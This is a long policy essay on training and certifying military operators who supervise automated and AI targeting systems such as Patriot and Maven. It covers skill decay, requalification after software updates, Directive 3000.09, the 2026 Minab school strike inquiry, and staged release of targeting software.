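Operators start losing skills as soon as they stop practising. The battalion that Hawley and Mares studied called air-battle skills "highly perishable" in its training programme. Hawley and Mares advised new soldiers to repeat the basics when they join a unit, especially if they left training school more than a month earlier.

Units guard against this with refresher training and repeated tests. The Department of War reports that Patriot reload crews, who move missiles from a transporter to a launcher, certify 90 days after a new member joins and every 180 days after that. But that schedule may not suit operators who judge tracks, because they have fewer chances to practise. Soldiers can practise reloading whenever they have a crane and an empty canister, while an operator on a quiet deployment may not see an ambiguous track for half a year.

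A unit could set the retest interval by measuring how fast its own crews decline. It would test all crews at the end of training, then a different third after one, three and six months. Each crew would take only one later test, because taking a test is also practice. Suppose crews catch 90% of false labels at first, and the share falls by three percentage points a month. They would drop below a 75% standard after five months, so a retest every six months would come too late. The unit could retest every four months, or give crews an hour of practice each month and measure again.

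Besides the fading of unused skill that Bainbridge described, Klein lists three ways in which "smart" technology can make its users less able.

First, it can stop skilled operators from using their expertise. Suppose an experienced operator can recognise an airliner from its steady climb, but a new display hides tracks that the computer classifies as harmless. If the computer hides a track by mistake, he can't use that skill to identify it.

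Second, the technology can slow learning, because a newcomer who has used only the filtered display has not seen hundreds of ordinary climbs to compare an unusual one with.

Third, it can teach habits that make expertise harder to develop later. The newcomer may keep waiting for a recommendation even after moving to a display that shows everything.

These problems need different remedies. A button that reveals the hidden tracks would help the experienced operator immediately, but the newcomer would need practice with the filter off. If he has already become passive, an instructor could require him to commit to his own judgement before the computer's label appears.

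Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers who keep deferring to AI form a habit of it, and gradually lose the ability to weigh moral decisions such as whether an attack is worth the risk to civilians. They call this "moral deskilling", and believe it can happen even when the AI's advice is better than the officer's own judgement would have been. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what is right in a particular situation, which he thought people acquire by repeatedly making such choices.

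They do not want officers to reject AI, and say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. Their argument is philosophical, but an army could test it. A staff college could randomly assign officers to plan attacks with or without AI recommendations for several months, then give both groups new cases without AI. Examiners who did not know each officer's group would judge whether he had noticed the important moral considerations. Both groups would also need to take the test before the course, to check that they started out equal.

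Some writers want the military to preserve manual skills in case the machines fail altogether. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article, argues that an enemy could hack many connected devices at once. It recommends that troops practise navigating, communicating and fighting with little help from computers, and that the Pentagon retire older stand-alone equipment more slowly, though it notes that this might cost more. It also suggests that operators with manual skills are more likely to notice when a system begins to go wrong.

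A good way to choose which manual skills to keep is to ask whether they help operators check the system's output. No Patriot crew could guide an interceptor by hand, so practising it would be pointless. Identifying tracks without the computer's label is worth practising because it prepares the crew for a failure and helps them check the label every day.

### When people move on

The Army tends to move soldiers out of air-battle jobs early, which deprives crews of trained operators and limits how long training can usefully be. If a soldier stays with a unit for 24 months and takes nine to complete the advanced tables, the unit gets 15 months of work from him at that level. If he needed 28 months to qualify, as a fast en route air traffic controller does, he would leave before he qualified. An army that wants longer training therefore has to keep people in the job longer, or it will spend more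 on instruction and have fewer qualified crews.

Hawley and colleagues point to Army aviation as a model. Its warrant officers are carefully selected specialists who remain pilots throughout their careers, while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. Instructors reportedly demand more of them as students. A similar career for air-defence operators would let the Army recover the cost of long training and give units more experienced people to coach beginners. The operators would need to be able to earn raises and promotions without moving to other jobs.

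In April 2026 the Army moved partly away from specialization. Task & Purpose reported that the Army was creating a job for about 300 soldiers who would operate and maintain both Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes. The Army planned to keep its specialist operators but have slightly fewer of them.

Air-defence units are among the Army's most often deployed, and soldiers who can fill several posts may relieve the strain on them. But learning to repair two systems leaves less time to train for the air battle. The assistants' course already had to cover both maintenance and the air battle in 2006. The Army could reduce the risk by letting the new soldiers work at a console only after they pass the same test as the specialists.

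Departures also break up crews whose remaining members are still skilled. Suppose a reload crew has five members who each stay for two years and leave at different times. The crew gets a new member about every five months. If it certifies 90 days after each arrival, it spends more than half its time not yet certified with its newest member. A two-person console crew with the same turnover changes once a year, but each change replaces half the crew. A commander can limit the disruption by having the new operator practise with the crew in a simulator before the old one leaves.

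### Requalifying after an update

New software can immediately make an operator's qualification out of date, even if he has forgotten nothing. After 2003, the Army developed a version of Patriot's software called Post-Deployment Build 6 to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test it in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, so a record of completed events alone would not have shown that the retraining had fallen short.

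The problem persisted as the software changed four times over about a decade. DOT&E reported in 2017 that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements in tests of Build 8, and that the same had been true of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7.

Repeating the whole qualification after every update would take too long, so a unit needs to know what has changed. Testers could find out by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. Suppose they use 2,000 tracks, and the old version mislabels 100 of them. If the new version corrects 45 of those mistakes but makes 15 new ones, it mislabels 70 tracks, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%.

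Operators need to know about the 60 labels that changed. If 12 of the 15 new mistakes involve helicopters, a crew that has learned to trust the system on helicopters is now in danger. If most of the corrections involve jets descending towards an air base, crews may go on doubting labels that are now reliable, and lose time or reject correct ones. In that case, a lesson on the update has to teach crews to be more suspicious of helicopter labels and less suspicious of labels on descending jets.

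After an update, the unit could requalify its operators in three steps. First, an instructor would explain the changes and ask operators to predict how the new version will label some of the affected tracks. Next, operators would practise on those tracks and see where their predictions were wrong. Finally, they would take a short test that mixes changed and familiar cases, with the same limits on missed errors and needless rejections as the original exam. Anyone who failed would stay off live duty with the new version until they passed. If the update changed only the colour of a menu, the unit could just send a notice.

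Ideally, a battery would keep the old version running until enough operators had qualified on the new one. That may be impossible if the update fixes a dangerous fault or the old version can no longer exchange data with other units. A commander could then turn off the functions that changed most, or require a second check on the affected kinds of track, until enough operators have qualified.

Targeting software makes this harder because it changes more often. XVIII Airborne Corps worked with new versions of Maven every 90 days. If each of Maven's roughly 80,000 users repeated an eight-hour course that often, they would spend more than 2.5 million hours a year on it. Most of them would not need to, so the Army could give the full test only to those who review or approve targets, and only when an update changes the recommendations they see.

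## Fielding systems before operators understand them

A software update can leave trained operators out of date for a few weeks. When an army issues a new system before working out how to teach it, every operator starts without adequate training, and no experienced colleague can correct them. Armed forces often accept this because they think waiting would be more dangerous. In 2026 the U.S. military used Maven in a major war while Army instructors were still writing the standard course on it.

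### How early fielding causes harm

When a system is first fielded, nobody knows all the ways it fails. Engineers test it in the conditions they have thought of, and units then use it in others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set limits on military AI, warns that learned systems fail without the warning signs that operators of older military software were trained to recognise. The first instructors have few failures to show, so their course is likely to cover mostly what the system does when it works.

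A unit may also keep procedures that made sense only with the old way of working. Suppose an analyst used to build each target file by hand, and a second officer had to compare it with the intelligence database before a strike. The comparison could catch the analyst's misreadings. New software now builds the file directly from the database, so the two always match, even if the database entry is ten years old. The officer still signs the form, and the unit thinks the check still works, but it no longer catches anything. To fix this, somebody has to realise that the officer now needs to compare the file with an independent source, such as last week's satellite image.

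Early successes can lead operators to trust a system too much, as happened with the Berlin students who had seen no early failure. If many units each tried a system that is wrong 5% of the time on 20 cases, about 36% of them (0.95^20) would see no errors. The first cases also tend to be easy, since a sensible commander tries a new tool on simple tasks first.

Commanders then ask for speed. Maven helped to pick and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. Many people shared the work, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets in advance, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each one. But in a headquarters that has worked at that pace, an officer who wants ten minutes to check something is asking for an exception.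 *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become normal they "carry the risk of trading out human consideration for a need of speed". Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

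Rushed fielding also makes the other problems harder to notice. A unit that has no time to check the system's outputs finds fewer mistakes, so its trust in the system stays high and instructors at home never hear about the failures they should be teaching.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. For both kinds, each service must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The service must also review the training periodically to make sure that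 operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

Before some autonomous weapons can be fielded, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also verify that the training has been shown to let operators exercise that judgement, and that operators and commanders use the training.

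Many systems are exempt from this review, however. They include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the latter engage equipment rather than people. The second exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. If so, the systems with the longest public record of operator error do not have to undergo this review, which covers operator readiness, although the services still have to certify their crews.

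The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the services' duty to certify operators, which is in a different part of the directive. On paper, then, a service with a waiver can field a weapon without the senior officials' review but still has to train the people who will use it.

The directive sets no minimum training hours, no pass mark and no limit on how many of a system's mistakes an operator may miss. So one service could certify its operators after an afternoon's briefing, and another after a year of practice with planted errors. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. Outsiders cannot easily find out how officials interpret it. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD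 stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to give any information about specific weapons and the review.

Maven probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems, because it recommends targets but does not attack them. The services therefore have to certify the operators of a drone that homes in on a truck, but probably not the analysts who use the software that recommended the truck as a target.

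Some people want to close this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, with doctrine and training to match. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

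### International rules

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and other states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Directive 3000.09 does not mention automation bias, so the declaration comes closer to describing the skill a supervising operator needs.

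Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a United Nations group of government experts. The group's 2023 report listed appropriate training and instructions for users among the measures states should take when necessary. According to The Cove, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group in September 2025. The same article quotes a November 2024 British defence policy calling for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO principles calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

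None of these provisions sets a measurable standard, since an examiner could not fail anybody for lacking "appropriate" judgement. Some of the vagueness is justified because no single number would suit both a missile crew and a supply officer. But a rule could require each service to set its own numbers for every system, such as the share of planted errors an operator must catch and the share of correct outputs the operator may reject.

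### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. As of early December, a published update is hard to find, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the services must do.

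The memorandum also ordered a curriculum on AI for national security staff within 120 days, by 3 October. The curriculum is meant to teach staff to use AI in line with official guidance and to keep up with its capabilities and limitations. In December, a Pentagon board was still working on "very basic" training requirements for all personnel. It is unclear whether the board's work is part of the same effort.

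Congress may go further. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would write the "human judgment" requirement into law. It would also require systems to let people intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Instructors could use those records to replay real mistakes and show operators which clues were available at the time. The draft would also have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. But Liang thinks the bill's path through Congress is uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

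The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its operational test office, which criticised the training of Patriot operators in 2017. The Senate draft would have that office check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. After the cut, the office would have to choose carefully which systems to examine, and it might have little time left to look at the people operating them.

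### Maven goes to war

The war on Iran began while the Army was still preparing to train operators on Maven. From 23 to 27 February 2026, the Army taught future instructors, according to Stenson. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. When the Army published her article on 10 March, instructors had yet to finish the standard operator course, and several training efforts still had to merge into one plan.

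Maven was already widely used by then. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes the Washington Post's description of the system, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, as "in daily use across most parts of the military". According to the Post, Claude had never before been used in major war operations. Adding a language model introduces new kinds of mistakes, such as a fluent summary that leaves out an important doubt. An analyst who had learned that Maven's image software struggled in snow would not have learned to check for such omissions.

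These dates do not show that the people who chose targets in Iran were untrained. The Army course was for soldiers across the force, and many of the targeting staff may have had long experience. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Maven was credited with providing targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. But without a common course, a headquarters that borrowed staff for the war could not assume that they had all learned the same things, or that anyone had tested them.

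### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Iranian officials later put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, Reuters).

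The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Any record that still placed it inside the base would have been at least about ten years out of date.

An official who was not authorised to speak publicly told NPR that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault for the strike on the Iranian school (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that the inquiry found officers at Central Command had generated the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still identified the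 school as part of the base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls its role "unclear" but reports, citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed "human error in wartime". GZERO Media complains that people now blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. RTÉ reported in March that the Pentagon was investigating whether AI had played any part.

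The preliminary findings contradicted President Trump's claims about the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September report, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

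The US government has not released the official findings that might settle the matter. On 19 May an American commander said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but was nearing its end. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress believed the investigators had submitted their report in April, and complained more than four months after the strike that they had not seen it. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The Pentagon had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

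No public evidence establishes that poor operator training caused the strike. The most consistent claim is that the data were old. Responsibility for that would lie first with whoever maintained the database, and a well-trained operator could have approved the target in good faith if the screen didn't show how old the data were. Training would matter more if the screen showed the age but nobody had taught the staff to look at it, or if recent images were available but the staff had stopped opening them. To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to publish what each person saw, how long they had and which checks the procedure required.

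### The case for speed

People who want to field AI quickly argue that delay is dangerous. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology while competitors kept developing their own. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

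The Pentagon is applying the same urgency to drones. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo from the project's leaders set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The memo also gave the leaders until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. These career fields could help with training, because soldiers who stay in one specialism have time to become good at it. But the services will have less than a year to recruit and train the first specialists before the command is due to open.

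Americans for Responsible Innovation supports tighter limits but accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy. AI can sort through more data than any staff could read. The side that decides faster has an advantage, and an autonomous vehicle can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link, while a remotely controlled one may become useless.

One argument for speed is that a system's limits show only in use. Maven offers some support for this. Analysts in Somalia found its flickering labels unbearable, and the war in Ukraine exposed its trouble with snow. However, people learn about a system's mistakes from using it only if somebody finds out which outputs were wrong, and after a strike in enemy territory they may never know. Use outside combat can also reveal faults, as it did for soldiers at Fort Bragg, who spent years finding them in Maven on their own training ranges.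 Directive 3000.09 separates "fielding" from tests, exercises and experiments, so an army can give soldiers a system to practise with long before anyone relies on it.

The argument that delay gets people killed is strongest when an enemy is already attacking. Suppose 50 drones attack a base each month. The existing defences stop 25 of them, and a new system would stop 40. Training the crews properly takes three months, so 45 more drones will get through if the commander waits. But suppose crews without the training would fire at a friendly aircraft about once a month, and trained crews only once in ten months. Waiting would then prevent two or three such mistakes.

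The right choice depends on what the drones hit, who is in the aircraft and how often drones attack. If only two drones attacked each month, waiting would let through about two more over the three months, while the danger to friendly aircraft would be the same. Advocates of fielding a system quickly therefore need to show that the threat is present now. They also need to compare the new system with the one it replaces, as this example does, because the old defences kill people by mistake too.

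Adversaries will not wait, but that is a weaker argument for fielding systems before operators are trained than it seems. An enemy who rushes a system to untrained crews may mostly endanger his own aircraft. American haste could also help an enemy directly. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego (2026)). If that happened in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. Operators can help defend against such manipulation only if they have learned what a manipulated output might look like.

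### The case for waiting

In his letter, Gallego asks the Pentagon how it will prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or the recommendations of decision-support systems. He is especially worried about a revised directive that shortens testing or makes it harder for operators to use their judgement. Other Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety rules and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

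Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that restrictions become much harder to add once units depend on a system and companies depend on the contracts. The same applies to training requirements. It is easy to withhold a system from a unit until its operators have passed a test, but it would be far harder to take the system away in the middle of a campaign because they failed.

Waiting until operators fully understand a system could mean never fielding it, because their knowledge will never be complete if the software changes every 90 days. They also need to use the system to learn how it behaves, since a lecture cannot teach them everything. Delay also harms people, including civilians whom a better system might have spared. Even the directive allows some risk, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the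 mission.

Slowing down each decision is not enough either. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. This would stop operators from approving targets as fast as they can click, but five seconds is barely enough to read a label, let alone check it. The crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A legal minimum might make matters worse if commanders came to treat five seconds as normal.

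### Restricted modes and staged release

An army can field a system in limited conditions before releasing it everywhere. In the drone example, suppose two-thirds of the attacks come at night, when no friendly aircraft are flying. The commander could use the new system only at night while the crews trained by day. It would stop 30 of the 45 extra drones during those three months, with almost no risk to friendly aircraft.

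Restrictions can apply to places, kinds of target, weather or the operating mode. Patriot's doctrine for aircraft is a mode restriction, because the crew has to authorise each shot. Such a restriction protects people only if the operator has the time and evidence to disagree with the computer. Hawley argued that a crew that approves everything has made the system automatic. Commanders also have to enforce the limits. Under the directive, they may not use a semi-autonomous weapon in an autonomous way without the necessary approval, but a headquarters in trouble will be tempted to lift any restriction it set for itself.

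A unit can run the new system alongside the old method for a while before anyone acts on its output. During this calibration period, analysts would choose targets in the usual way and record their judgement before seeing what the software recommends. Somebody would investigate the disagreements, along with a sample of the cases where the analyst and the software agreed, since both may have relied on the same outdated record. This would show the unit where the software fails and show analysts how often they were right to disagree with it.

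This takes a fair number of cases. If the software gets 59 in a row right, the unit can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, because a worse system would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. The result holds only for the conditions in which the unit tested the software. A unit that expects to work in desert, forest, city, snow and rain would need 59 checked cases in each, or 295 in total, and more if the software made any mistakes.

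The table sets out one way to release targeting software in stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What the unit must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Recommends targets on a range that includes decoys and civilian vehicles | Operators catch enough planted errors without rejecting too many correct outputs |
| Calibration | Runs beside the old method, and nobody acts on its output | Staff have measured its errors in each condition |
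| Restricted use | Recommends real targets, but only in conditions where it did well | Independent checks find no new kind of error |
| Full use | Recommends targets in all the conditions that staff have tested | Staff go back a stage after a major update or a move to a new region |

The last row matters because units in a staged release can easily advance without ever being moved back. A unit that earned full use in a desert should return to calibration when it moves to a city, even if its commander is used to having the software. The directive already requires new tests of a weapon after significant software changes, but it does not expressly require operators to requalify. A service could add that rule.

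Staged release also needs staff who can check the software's output, and a unit at war may have none to spare. One solution is to release the system first to a few units whose operators have trained the longest, and have them pass on what they find. But these operators should not be so skilled that their results mislead other units. Even if the best analysts in the Army catch 90% of the errors, an ordinary headquarters may catch far fewer.

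Operators can learn from mistakes in other units only if somebody collects them. The Senate draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose a fault affects one track in 2,000, and a battery handles 500 tracks a month. Its crew will see the fault about once every four months and may dismiss it as a fluke. Twenty such batteries that pool their reports will record it about five times a month. An instructor could then work out what the cases have in common and prepare a lesson within weeks.

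Near misses are especially useful because operators can learn from them without anyone having died. They are also easy to hide, so soldiers who expect punishment may not report them. A repository would therefore work best if commanders treated honest reports as contributions to training and punished only recklessness and concealment. Secrecy is another obstacle. Instructors may be able to read classified findings about a mistake, but the analysts they teach may not, and those analysts need at least a version that explains what went wrong.

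A headquarters could do some of this even in a fast campaign. If it handled 1,000 targets a day, a separate team could use fresh sources to re-examine one in ten before the strike. By the next morning, the team would have checked 100 cases and might have a first list of mistakes for operators to watch for.
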